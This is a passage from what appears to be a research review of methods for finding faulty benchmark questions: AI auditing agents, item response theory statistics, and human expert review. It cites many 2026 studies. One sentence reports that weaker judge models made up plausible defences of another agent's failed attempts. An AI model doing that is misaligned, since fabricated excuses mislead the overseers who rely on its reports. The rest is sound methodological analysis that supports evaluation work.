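Jin and colleagues then corrected questions instead of removing them. They took 100 random questions from BIRD's larger development set, corrected 48, and retested 16 text-to-SQL systems. Twelve scored higher and four lower. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%, partly because it lost credit for some mistakes it had shared with the annotators. The new ranking correlated only weakly with the old one (0.32, where 1 would mean the same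 order).

This is better evidence of damage than a rise after removing tasks, because every system answered the same number of questions before and after. But it isn't fully independent of the agent, because Jin and colleagues revised each question up to three times to reach agreement with SAR-Agent. The corrected answers may therefore favour the agent's reading where more than one was reasonable.

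### Checking what the agent didn't flag

To estimate how many faults an agent missed, people also need to review a random sample of unflagged questions. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled both flagged and unflagged items from their dataset of ten people's conversations with an AI companion. Each test item is labeled with where to find the information needed for a good reply, such as in the current exchange or an earlier one, and includes a written reason.

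A model that had no part in building the dataset audited all 1,533 items. It flagged 395 as having a written reason that failed to justify the recorded location. People then read 40 flagged items and confirmed 34 (85%). They also read 50 unflagged items and found nothing wrong.

Finding no faults in a sample of 50 unflagged items doesn't mean the rest have none. If a share q of unflagged items were faulty, the chance of drawing 50 sound ones would be (1 − q)^50. This stays above 5% until q reaches 5.8%, so about 6% of unflagged items could still be faulty. The limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of items reviewed, so getting it below 1% takes about 300 items.

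The agent flagged 395 of the 1,533 items. If 85% of those flags are correct, they account for about 336 bad reasons, or 22% of the dataset. The 1,138 unflagged items could contain up to 66 more, which would raise the total to 26%. The agent would then have caught about 84% of the bad reasons, which is still good recall.

The same clean sample would be much less reassuring where flags are rare. In the invented dataset with a 10% base rate, the agent misses 40 of the 100 faults, leaving them among 895 unflagged questions. A reviewer who reads 50 of those questions has about a 10% chance of finding no faults.

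The bad reasons in RealCompanion didn't necessarily mean bad labels, and Behnam and colleagues checked the labels separately. They read 119 unflagged items and found no fault in the reference replies or the cited messages, which limits the miss rate to about 2.5%. The same agent was noticeably less precise on labels than on reasons, as people confirmed between half and three quarters of its label flags, depending on the kind of item.

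### When the instructions are wrong

The audit's first instruction to the model misdescribed the reference replies for messages that open a conversation, and it gave no guidance on groups of messages written by the companion. After Behnam and colleagues corrected the instruction and ran the audit again, the number of items with a major finding fell by a third, from 952 to 633, without any change to the dataset.

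Most of the difference came from complaints about the wording of the written reasons. The number of items whose only major finding was such a complaint fell from 396 to 91. The number of flags that raised a material question about an item fell only from 459 to 443, and the two runs matched on whether an item got such a flag for 1,434 of 1,530 items. A headline rate that counted every major finding would have dropped from 62% to 41%, while one limited to material flags would have stayed near 30%.

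People can also misread an agent's output. In a separate audit of the dataset's written questions, Behnam and colleagues at first counted every proposed change of category as a fault, which put the share of faulty questions at 44.1%. Competent annotators can disagree about which category fits a question, so the team stopped counting these disagreements as errors. Reading a few dozen flags from a trial run would probably have exposed both this mistake and the faulty instruction before either produced a headline number.

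## How many known faults does an agent miss?

Recall is harder to measure than precision because it also depends on the faults the agent didn't flag. A reviewer can look for those faults by reading a random sample of unflagged questions, as Behnam and colleagues did, but this is slow when misses are rare. If 4% of the unflagged questions are faulty, the reviewer has to read about 25 to find one fault and about 750 to find 30.

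*KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark that adapts existing questions, used language models to check each new question against a list of criteria. Human annotators then found at least one defect in 49 of the 301 questions that passed every check (16.3%), most often in readability. These figures don't give the models' recall, which also depends on how many defective questions they caught. Recall would be 50% if they had caught 49 and 90% if they had caught 441.

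Recall is usually measured as the share of a known-fault set that the agent finds. A known-fault set is a collection of faults that somebody identified without the agent. For question-and-answer data, these sets can be very small. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), which uses models' answer probabilities to pick out suspect multiple-choice questions, matched 373 of its MMLU questions to the expert labels in MMLU-Redux. Only 9 of the 373 were faulty, so each fault found or missed changes recall by 11 percentage points. A method that caught six of the nine would have a measured recall of 67%, but its true recall could plausibly be from 35% to 88%.

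### Where known faults come from

| Source | Advantage | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' later fixes | The people who run the benchmark thought the fault worth fixing | The set holds only faults that somebody noticed, which may be the easy ones |
| Expert revisions | Experts reread every question in a sample | Some revisions fix nothing, and experts miss faults too |
| Defects confirmed by a benchmark's authors | The people who know the task best agree that the fault is real | An auditing tool may have found the faults in the first place |
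| Planted defects | The location is known, and the supply is unlimited | The planted change may be harmless, unlike natural faults, or the cause of a second fault |

The bias toward easy faults can be large. Suppose a benchmark has 50 obvious faults and 50 subtle ones, and that the maintainers and the agent each find 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. The agent's true recall is 50%. But the maintainers' list contains 40 obvious faults and 10 subtle ones, and the agent finds 32 of those obvious faults and 2 of the subtle ones. Its recall measured against the list is therefore 34/50, or 68%.

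Even careful reviews miss faults. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in their paper on *Veritas*, a system that writes grading programs for agent tasks, give SWE-bench as an example. After 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of them and drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. A year later, other researchers found that 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong solutions. If an agent had flagged one of those 26 tasks before then, it would have looked like a false alarm.

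Planting defects removes the need to find existing faults, but the planted defects also need checking. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which tests AI reviewers of scientific papers, a language model planted the errors. A manual check of a sample found that 82.5% were valid errors. The paper warns that a model may plant mistakes that other models detect easily, which would make recall look too high.

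A planted defect can also create a second one. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) planted rule violations in the records of financial agents. In one version of the test, the planted change broke both the intended rule and a rule against unrecorded edits. The first answer key listed only the intended violation, so an auditor lost points for correctly reporting the unrecorded edit. The paper had to recalculate the scores with both violations in the key.

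### BenchGuard on two scientific benchmarks

Tu and colleagues, in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, measured BenchGuard's recall on one set of author-confirmed defects and one set of expert revisions. BenchGuard audits tasks that require an agent to write a program or analyse data. It gives a model the instruction, the reference solution, the grading script and the details of the computing environment, and asks it to find where they disagree. The main experiments use one prompt per task. The model can't open other files or run anything, so BenchGuard is simpler than a verifier agent.

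The first set contains 12 defects from ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts helped review. In one, the instruction names one heart-recording file, but the reference solution reads another. In a second, the instruction asks for drugs as SMILES strings (a text code for molecules), but the grading script looks for drug names.

A language model compared BenchGuard's findings with the known defects. A match is exact if the finding describes the same underlying problem as the defect, and partial if it only points to the right area. The fourth column below shows what share of BenchGuard's findings on the faulty tasks matched a known defect at least partly.

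| Model | Exact recall | Exact or partial recall | Findings that matched | Cost, 102 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 58% | 75% | 41% | $0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 75% | 58% | $3.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 75% | 47% | $2.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83% | 92% | 58% | $9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 92% | 52% | $6.00 |
| All five combined | 92% | 100% | – | $22.72 |

These recall figures don't come from an independent test, as Tu and colleagues say, because BenchGuard's own auditing found the 12 defects before the benchmark's authors confirmed them. A fault that the audit missed can't be in the set. If ScienceAgentBench had 20 faults, an audit that found 12 would have a recall of 60%, but it would score 100% when measured against its own discoveries. The set can still help to compare models, although a model that contributed many of the discoveries would have an advantage.

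The second set is a fairer test. It comes from BIXBench, a benchmark of bioinformatics questions with recorded answers. Independent experts had re-reviewed 50 of the questions and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 separately fixable issues.

| Model | Exact recall | Exact or partial recall | Findings that matched | Cost, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 46% | 96% | 83% | $0.53 |
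| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 58% | 77% | $2.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 88% | 56% | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 79% | 68% | $5.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 58% | 60% | $3.64 |
| All five combined | 83% | 96% | – | $14.38 |

Every model's exact recall was lower here than on ScienceAgentBench. This is probably partly because the set is independent, but the two benchmarks also have different kinds of faults.

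The share of findings that matched is only a rough measure of precision, because it covers just the 17 revised questions and a real fault that the experts overlooked counts as a mismatch. If only exact matches count, the share falls to between 23% and 47%.

The best single model exactly identified 13 of the 24 issues, and the models combined identified 20. But together they also produced 383 findings for 50 questions, and 272 of those didn't match any expert revision even partly. Sorting through them took less than an hour, which is worth it for seven more faults. Requiring agreement between models would shorten the list but lose most of the benefit. Exact recall would fall to 15 issues if at least two models had to agree, and to 11 if at least three did.

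The exact figures also depend on which model judges the matches. The combined models found 20 issues with Gemini 3.0 Flash as the judge, 19 with GPT-5.4, and 17 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tu and colleagues checked the exact matches behind the figure of 20 by hand and found none wrong.

The experts' revisions are also an imperfect record of which questions are faulty. One revision told solvers to report a difference as a decimal and not a percentage, but the grader already accepted both, so an auditor that doesn't flag the original wording has arguably not missed a fault.

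BenchGuard also comes as a set of instructions for coding agents, which can explore a benchmark's files themselves. With these instructions, OpenAI's Codex found 20 of the 24 BIXBench issues, as many as the five models combined, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 14. On ScienceAgentBench, Claude Code found 10 of 12 issues and Codex found 7, so recall on one benchmark is a poor basis for choosing an agent.

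### Auto Benchmark Audit and the maintainers' fixes

Wang and colleagues tested Auto Benchmark Audit, whose auditor can open files and run commands, on the same two sets. They used Claude Opus 4.6 and the same matching judge to allow a direct comparison with BenchGuard. They also tested it on a third set, from Terminal-Bench 2.

| Known-fault set | Faults | Exact recall | Exact or partial recall |
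|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 12 | 83.3% | 91.7% |
| BIXBench | 24 | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 21 | 66.7% | 81.0% |

On ScienceAgentBench, the auditor's result equals BenchGuard's with the same model. On BIXBench, the auditor found 15 issues exactly, compared with 13 for BenchGuard. This difference is weak evidence that tools help.

The Terminal-Bench result is the most informative of the three, because the benchmark's maintainers prepared their fixes without seeing the audit. These faults had also survived human review, which averaged three hours per Terminal-Bench 2 task, according to *Every benchmark is broken*, a blog post about an earlier model-based audit.

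The maintainers' fix covered 22 tasks. Wang and colleagues kept only the changes that corrected something that could confuse an agent, such as a test with requirements missing from the prompt. That left 21 issues in 18 tasks. The other four tasks had only changes of the kinds they excluded, such as extra computing resources, repairs to the reference solution alone and updates to outdated software.

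The auditor found 14 of the 21 issues exactly and 17 at least partly. Exact recall was therefore 66.7%, but with so few issues the uncertainty range is about 45% to 83%. The auditor had no matching findings on the four excluded tasks. Counting each as one missed fault would lower exact recall to 56%. Excluding these tasks is reasonable for a study of unfair tasks, but it favours the auditor if the aim is to find everything that needs repair.

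The partial figure can also overstate how many faults a maintainer would learn about from the findings alone, because it can include problems the auditor noticed but never filed. The auditor had recordings of agents attempting the tasks. The audit of 34,285 tasks had none, so that audit's recall was probably lower.

The maintainers' list was incomplete. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re report faults in 28 of the 89 tasks, at least six more tasks than the earlier fix covered. They used automated checks and a model as a judge, and corrected the faults in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Their list would make a larger set of known faults, but a less independent one, because it may favor faults that models can detect.

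Wang and colleagues also mention two SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives as examples of unreliable grading. Their auditor rated both as major issues without searching the web or looking up the fixes. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI presumably chose clear examples, and two faults are too few to estimate a recall rate.

### Flagging a task without finding its fault

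Counting the faulty tasks an agent flags is easier than checking whether it found the actual faults, but the count can be badly misleading. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, a 2026 conference paper, measures the difference with Task Verification Bench. This test uses defects that benchmark makers acknowledged in later updates. It gives an agent the original version of each task and counts a defect as found only if the agent identifies it correctly, which the paper calls root-cause matching.

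One BIXBench question shows why the two counts differ. In revising it, the experts specified how flexible a fitted curve should be, named the software to use, and explained that "frequency ratio" meant the proportion of bacterial strain 287. The last change can greatly alter the answer. If a culture of two strains has three cells of strain 287 for every cell of the other, the ratio is 3 and the proportion is 0.75. None of BenchGuard's five models detected this ambiguity.

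Suppose an agent reports only that the question doesn't name the software. It has flagged the one faulty question, so its recall by question is 100%, but it has found only one of the three faults, so its recall by root cause is 33%. If the maintainers act on the report, they will name the software, but solvers still won't know whether to answer 3 or 0.75. An agent that reported only a harmless detail of the grading would also score 100% by question, but 0% by root cause.

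*Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* found that counting every faulty task an agent flagged, even when it missed the actual fault, overstated detection by up to 54 percentage points. For example, the gap would be that large if an agent flagged 90 of 100 faulty tasks but identified the fault in only 36. When a detection counted only if the agent identified the defect's root cause, GPT-5.4 running in Codex found between 35% and 60% of the defects, depending on whether the tasks came from SWE-bench or from one of two parts of Terminal-Bench.

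Flagging a task for the wrong reason still has some value, because it leads a person to look at a faulty task. But a reviewer who checks only the stated reason will reject the flag and leave the fault in place. The looser count is therefore appropriate only if reviewers recheck the whole task whenever the agent flags it.

### When the agent blames its own code

An auditing agent with access to a benchmark's test harness, the software that runs the benchmark's tests on a solution, can write a correct solution and see whether the tests reject it. But *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* found that GPT-5.4, when given the harness, tended to blame its own code for failures that the benchmark had caused. Gemini was less prone to this, and the choice of model mattered more than the design of the auditing procedure.

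*Verifying the Verifiers* found the opposite mistake. It tested models that examine another agent's failed attempt and decide whether the agent or the task was at fault. Weaker models too often blamed the task and made up plausible defences of the agent. The two papers' results may differ because of whose work the model was judging, but the papers also tested different models. An audit that relies on failed attempts should therefore include some failures whose cause people have already established.

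BenchGuard's results also show that extra evidence doesn't always help. When Tu and colleagues added an agent-written program for each ScienceAgentBench task, with a warning not to assume it was correct, GPT-5.4's exact recall rose from 7 to 10 of the 12 defects. When they added summaries of agents' attempts on BIXBench, Gemini 3.0 Flash improved from 11 to 16 of the 24 issues, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 13 to 8.

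### A planted fault as a control

The auditor in *Veritas* is an agent that reads grading programs and looks for correct solutions they would reject or wrong ones they would accept. Zhang and colleagues tested it on one program written to be correct and another with a planted defect. It reported nothing on the first and found the defect in the second.

Including a correct program is good practice, because an auditor that flags every program would find any planted defect. But with one defective program and one correct one, the control can detect only a very poor auditor. An auditor that finds half of all defects and wrongly flags half of all correct programs would still pass one time in four.

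Real grading programs were also much harder to audit than the clean result on the control suggested. On 82 tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, the same auditor reported 723 suspected defects, and only 158 survived a second agent's attempt to refute them.

Planting many defects would give a better estimate of recall, if someone confirms that each one matters. Zhang and colleagues use a suitable method for a different purpose. They delete one check from a grading program and run the program on solutions whose correctness they already know. If the program accepts a wrong solution it previously rejected, the deletion has created a real fault.

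Without such a test, many planted defects may be harmless. When Zhang and colleagues cut short or corrupted correct solutions to Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks, 34 of the 133 altered solutions still met every requirement.

### Unclear questions and broken software

The recall figures cover different kinds of faults. Of the 24 BIXBench issues, 21 are in the wording and 3 are errors in the reference solution or answer. Of the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects, 7 are in the instructions, 4 in the reference solutions and 1 in the grading script. The Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench sets include more faults in tests and software environments, and the *Veritas* control covers only grading software. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* concludes that agents can save people considerable work on faults in the text, but checking the surrounding software still needs human expertise.

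BIXBench is therefore the closest of these sets to an ordinary collection of questions and answers, but most of its faults are choices made in the reference solution and not specified in the question, such as which genes to include. An auditor can find many of them by comparing the question with the solution. A search question usually has no reference program to compare with, and the evidence for a rival answer may be in a document that the auditor never opens. So recall on BIXBench could be much higher than recall on rival answers, which none of these sets measures.

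## Does an agent find more than a comparison of many models' answers?

A cheaper way to find suspicious questions, which needs no search, is to use a table that records whether each model's answer to each question matched the reference answer. Public leaderboards already have such tables for many benchmarks. If capable models' answers repeatedly differ from a reference answer, that reference answer may be flawed.

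In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) tried an early version of this comparison with four models, including GPT-4, and four prompts. The models judged whether a short text was consistent with a source passage. The researchers averaged the models' probabilities for each label and selected the examples where the average favoured a different label from the recorded one. Two of the authors then relabelled these examples without seeing either label.

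Nahum and colleagues found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels, depending on the dataset. Fewer than half of the disagreements between the models and the recorded labels were label errors, but when the models were more than 95% confident, over two thirds were. The error rates are minimums, because the researchers accepted the recorded label whenever the models agreed with it.

Disagreement alone is a poor guide on hard questions, where most models are wrong. It helps to look at which models disagree.

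### When strong models do worse than weak ones

Item response theory, a method from human testing, gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The chance that the model answers the question correctly is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

If a = 1.5 and b = 0, a model with ability −1 has an 18% chance of answering correctly, and a model with ability 1 has an 82% chance. A larger a widens this gap. If a is negative, stronger models do worse, which is unusual for a sound question.

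A wrong reference answer can cause this. Strong models work out the true answer and lose the mark, while some weak models guess and happen to match the reference. Here is an invented example with ten weak and ten strong models:

| Question | Weak models that match | Strong models that match | Correlation between strength and matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.61 |
| Suspicious | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | −0.44 |

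Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a version with two more numbers per question:

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

Here c is the chance that a very weak model matches the reference answer, and d is the chance that a very strong one does. If the reference answer is wrong, d should be low. Estimating d directly is unreliable, so they fit each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. Their score is the difference in how well the two versions fit:

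Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

Here ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model, which is higher when the fit is better. A positive score means a falling curve fits better than a rising one. In the invented example, the sound question scores about −0.21 and the suspicious one about 0.10.

### The audit with 114 models

Land and Bikel ran 114 models on 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Four are preference benchmarks, where a model picks the best of two or more responses. The other three are GPQA Diamond and multiple-choice versions of GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

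One GSM8K question asks how many apples Marin and his neighbour Nancy eat in 30 days if each eats 4 a day. The reference answer is 150, which would be right if Nancy ate only one apple a day. The correct answer is 240, which isn't among the options. This question scored 0.105.

Among the 200 highest-scoring questions, 95% had a wrong reference answer, according to labels that came mainly from GPT-5.4. It labelled the questions after reading other models' arguments for the reference answer and for the main alternative. Land and Bikel read the highest-scoring questions themselves and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended a reference answer when either answer was acceptable.

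The 95% also leaves out questions with no single best answer. If those count as faulty, 81% of the 874 questions with a positive score were faulty, compared with 3% of the rest. That is roughly 710 faulty questions with a positive score and 550 without one, so recall was only a little over half.

The result also applies mostly to preference benchmarks, which supplied 842 of the 874 suspects. In the multiple-choice version of GSM8K, only 5 of 1,317 questions had a positive score, although an earlier human review found 88 invalid questions among 997 from the original GSM8K. The multiple-choice format may hide some faults, because a model that reads an ambiguous question differently may not find its own answer among the options.

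Ranking questions by how many of the ten strongest models rejected the reference answer is much simpler and did nearly as well, with a precision of 91.5% in the top 200. Both methods need a range of models, though. Precision in the top 100 of Land and Bikel's ranking fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with 7.

### Fantastic Bugs and its human reviewers

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, had people check the suspects. Their method, developed at Stanford, starts from the usual practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that average captures everything relevant about a model's ability, then models that get one question right should be at least as likely as others to get any other question right. They measure this in three ways:

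- **Tetrachoric correlation** estimates how closely the skills behind two questions are related, using only right and wrong results. They average it over all the other questions.
- **The scalability coefficient** compares a question's association with all the others to what chance would produce.
- **Item-total correlation** measures whether models that do well on the question also have high total scores.

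A negative value suggests that a question is faulty but doesn't prove it. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a question can also have a negative value because it tests a different skill from the rest of the benchmark.

Specialists, including two medical professionals and a native Thai speaker, reviewed 50 questions chosen with the first statistic from each of nine benchmarks. The highest share they confirmed as invalid on any benchmark was 84% (42 of 50). On GSM8K, they also found 16 invalid questions that the earlier human review had missed.

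Many of the faults were in the grading. One question asks for the total price of popsicles and ice cream bars, and the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A verifier agent that saw only the question and the reference answer would find nothing wrong. A prompt from a safety benchmark asks for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" who runs a technology company. "Bird" is slang for a woman here, but models that misread it and wrote about actual birds got better marks.

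Truong and colleagues also tried a language model as a first reviewer, to save the experts time. The model gets the question, the reference answer and several models' responses, decides whether the question is valid and gives a short reason, which an expert then checks. They tested OpenAI's o1 on the first 100 GSM8K questions and reported a precision of 98%. Of the roughly 30 invalid questions, about 28 had grading faults and only about one had a wrong reference answer. The test therefore gives little evidence that o1 can recognise wrong reference answers.

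### Which statistic works best

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, compared many statistics on the same known faults. They scored each statistic by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen faulty question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing would score 0.5. Their own statistic, the signed isotonic R², measures how well results on one question predict results on another, assuming the relationship only rises or only falls. A relationship in the wrong direction counts against the question.

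| Statistic | High-school mathematics | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (b) | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Discrimination (a) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Difficulty did worst on all three, which supports looking at which models fail a question and not just how many. The scores may be somewhat too high, because some of the known faults came from the Fantastic Bugs review, which used a similar statistic to choose its questions. Faults that such statistics can't detect were therefore less likely to be on the list.

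The choice of models can matter more than the choice of statistic. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) used three sets of six models to flag questions on which stronger models did unexpectedly badly. They flagged 3.8% of GSM8K questions with one set and 28.1% with another.

Human exams have thousands of test-takers, whereas a benchmark may have results from fewer than a hundred models, many of them trained on similar data. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that benchmark data often doesn't meet the assumptions of the standard estimation methods. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

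### What the two approaches cost and return

If a table of the models' results already exists, computing the statistics costs almost nothing. Truong and colleagues needed about a minute of computing for a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Otherwise, someone has to run all the models first. At half a cent per answer, one answer from each of 114 models would cost $0.57 per question, about the same as the $0.60 that Wang and colleagues paid for an agent to audit one task. For search questions, where one attempt can take dozens of tool calls, running that many models would probably cost far more than an audit.

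The statistics rank questions without giving reasons, and Land and Bikel call their ranking "a review queue and not a relabeling". One of their high-scoring questions asks how far a hawk's prey travels as it falls along a curve. The benchmark offers two responses, 198.7 m and 202.7 m, and marks the first as correct. The score of 0.252 showed only that strong models tended to choose 202.7 m. Land and Bikel traced the question to its source and found that the correct answer was 209.1 m, so both responses were wrong. The mistake was introduced when the problem was converted into a ten-option question for another benchmark.

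A verifier agent can do this kind of work itself. Each finding from Wang and colleagues' auditor includes the evidence, an explanation of why the problem matters and a suggested fix, so a reviewer can check the argument without starting from scratch.

Unlike an agent's report, the table of results can reveal models that agree with wrong answers unusually often. Land and Bikel found that one reward model (a model that scores other models' responses) agreed with 78% of the suspect reference answers on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have been trained on the benchmarks' data, although the results alone can't prove this.

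### Faults that leave no pattern

A question that every model answers the same way doesn't distinguish strong models from weak ones. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 such questions before fitting their curves. On 27 of them, all the generative models had rejected the reference answer. Land and Bikel read these and judged 22 to be mislabelled and 5 to be matters of taste. On the other 1,658, every model agreed with the reference answer, so no statistic based on matches could show whether any of those answers was wrong. An agent might find such an error by opening a source or running a calculation, though its model may share the others' mistake.

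Very hard benchmarks have the opposite problem. When the best models solved fewer than 2% of FrontierMath's problems, all the models failed nearly every problem, so their failures did little to distinguish wrong reference answers from right ones.

Comparing models' answers can also easily miss a second correct answer. Suppose six of ten strong models give the reference answer and the other four give a different answer that is equally correct, while only one of ten weak models gives the reference answer. The question looks sound because the strong models match the reference more often than the weak ones. An agent that searches for other correct answers could find the second one, and it could get that candidate from the four models' responses.

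The statistics can also wrongly flag questions with a tempting wrong option. Weak models may guess at random while stronger ones all choose that option, which is the same pattern a wrong reference answer produces. Land and Bikel think this explains the six GPQA Diamond questions with positive scores. They treated all of that benchmark's reference answers as correct because experts had validated them, so some of the six questions could still be faulty.

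### Using statistics to choose what the agent reads

No study appears to have compared the faults that a verifier agent and these statistics find in the same questions. GPQA Diamond would be an easy place to start. Wang and colleagues' agent flagged five of its questions as having major issues and Land and Bikel's statistic flagged six, but the published counts don't show how many questions both flagged.

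The closest comparison is in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, which replaced the wrong options in multiple-choice questions with city names and flagged questions that models still got wrong. This method found two of the nine known faults in its MMLU sample, with no false alarms. Adding flags from GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, found two more faults but added seven false alarms. GPT-4o-mini worked from a prompt without searching, so this result shows little about what an agent would add.

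The two approaches can also be combined by using the statistics to choose which questions the agent examines. At $0.60 per question, auditing all 19,164 questions that Land and Bikel scored would cost about $11,500, compared with about $520 for only the 874 with a positive score.

The agent's flags would also be more reliable on the shorter list, because about 81% of its questions are faulty, compared with 6.6% of the whole set. An agent with 60% recall and a 5% false alarm rate would have a precision of about 46% on the whole set and 98% on the list. But if its recall is the same on both, checking only the list would find about 34% of all the faulty questions instead of 60%, because the list leaves out many of them.

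An auditor can catch some of the faults the statistics miss by also giving the agent every question on which all the models reject the reference answer, plus a random sample of the rest. If people also check that sample, they can estimate how many faults the statistics missed. Truong and colleagues' design includes most of these steps, with statistics to rank questions, a language model to review them and experts to check its reasons. But they tested the language model on the first 100 questions of GSM8K rather than on the questions their statistics had picked, so nobody yet knows how well the full sequence works.

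## Who is right when the agent and the human reviewer disagree?

If a reviewer wrongly rejects a valid flag, the agent's measured precision falls even though the agent was right. Researchers can measure how often reviewers make such mistakes by hiding items with known answers among the ones being reviewed.

### Experts on hidden check items

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues ran this test in *DeepFact* (2026) on research reports written by AI agents. They recruited PhD students in fields such as control theory and public health, each with a first-author paper in the area. Each student proposed six research questions, received reports on them, and chose three reports to check sentence by sentence. Students had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay.

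About a quarter of the sentences were check items, and roughly four in five of these were false. The researchers made the false ones by adding mistakes typical of AI reports to real sentences, such as misattributed citations, reversed causes and effects, or overgeneralised findings. They confirmed by hand that each change had introduced an error. For the true ones, they picked narrow claims with a citation, had a language model check them against the cited source, and reviewed the result themselves. When they later showed the experts how they had made the items, the experts agreed with 99.3% of the recorded verdicts.

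Working alone, the experts judged only 87 of the 143 check items correctly (60.8%). Someone who rejected every sentence would have scored 84%, because 120 of them were false. Only 23 were true, so at least 33 of the experts' 56 mistakes were false sentences that they accepted. A reviewer who accepts a faulty question in the same way will reject a valid flag.

The test set had 15 reports, three per expert, which suggests that there were only about five experts.

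### Audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues responded with a procedure called audit-then-score, which treats the labels as open to revision:

1. Experts label each claim and give a reason. This is the first version of the benchmark.
2. A verifier agent judges every claim. Wherever it disagrees with the label, it must submit its own verdict and the evidence for it.
3. An auditor, either a person or another agent, compares this evidence with the reason on record and accepts the change only if the new case is stronger.
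4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark.
5. Only then do the researchers score the verifier, using the new version.

The same experts served as auditors for three rounds, each with a stronger agent. Their accuracy on the check items rose to about 80% after the first round, 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third. The published percentages for the first round correspond to these counts:

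| Who was right at first | Check items | Expert's verdict after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 64 | Right on all 64 |
| Only the agent | 40 | Right on 32, wrong on 8 |
| Only the expert | 23 | Right on 19, wrong on 4 |
| Neither | 16 | Wrong on all 16 |

The agent was right in 40 of the 63 disputes (63%), so neither side deserved automatic trust. The experts' final verdict was right in 51 of them (81%). They corrected none of the 16 items that both sides had got wrong, because only a disagreement prompted a second look.

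Some of the improvement may have come from the experts looking at the same claims again. The experiment had no comparison group that rechecked its labels without an agent's help.

How often the challenger wins also depends on how the dispute was raised. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used disagreement among models to flag questions in cybersecurity benchmarks, and a verifier then checked 998 of them against official sources. The verifier upheld the recorded answer in 65.4% of cases and found it wrong in 23.8%.

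Reviewing only the disagreements also favours the agent when it is being scored. The review can turn an apparent mistake by the agent into a correct answer, but it doesn't look for mistakes where the agent and the human reviewer agreed. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) acknowledges this problem in its review of 46 disagreements.

Huang and colleagues tested an agent on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and it disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of these cases, the dataset's own evidence didn't support its label. For the other 17, experts compared the two arguments without knowing which was the agent's. They sided with the dataset on six and the agent on four, and could not decide on seven. After this review, Huang and colleagues estimated the agent's accuracy at 94.7%, up from 84.6%. The estimate counts the agent as right in all 12 cases where the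 evidence didn't support the label, although some of those labels could still be correct.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares two automated judges, uses a better design. Its reviewers did not see the recorded labels, and they also checked a control sample of items that both judges had apparently got right. The paper uses the corrected accuracy only to test how much the result depends on the labels.

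### Terminal-Bench 2

Human review of Terminal-Bench 2 took an average of three hours per task, but a later audit by a model still reported faults. A researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 the instructions, files, reference solution and tests for each task and asked it to rate the tests from 1 to 5. Claude gave the tests for 15 tasks a 3 or lower. The researcher then read these tasks, confirmed problems in ten, disagreed with Claude about two, and lacked the expertise to judge the other three.

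In one confirmed case, the reference solution accepted some IP addresses that the instructions ruled out, and the tests didn't check for them. In one rejected case, Claude wrongly flagged a chess task's tests as missing certain edge cases. All ten confirmations rest on the judgement of the person who ran the audit.

Buchanan and colleagues later repaired 28 tasks, 14 of which their audit had newly identified. Their agents could propose changes, but maintainers made the decisions. The agents' flags had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4% against the final repairs, which implies that about 20 of 35 flagged tasks were repaired. This is not an independent test, because the audit influenced which tasks were repaired.

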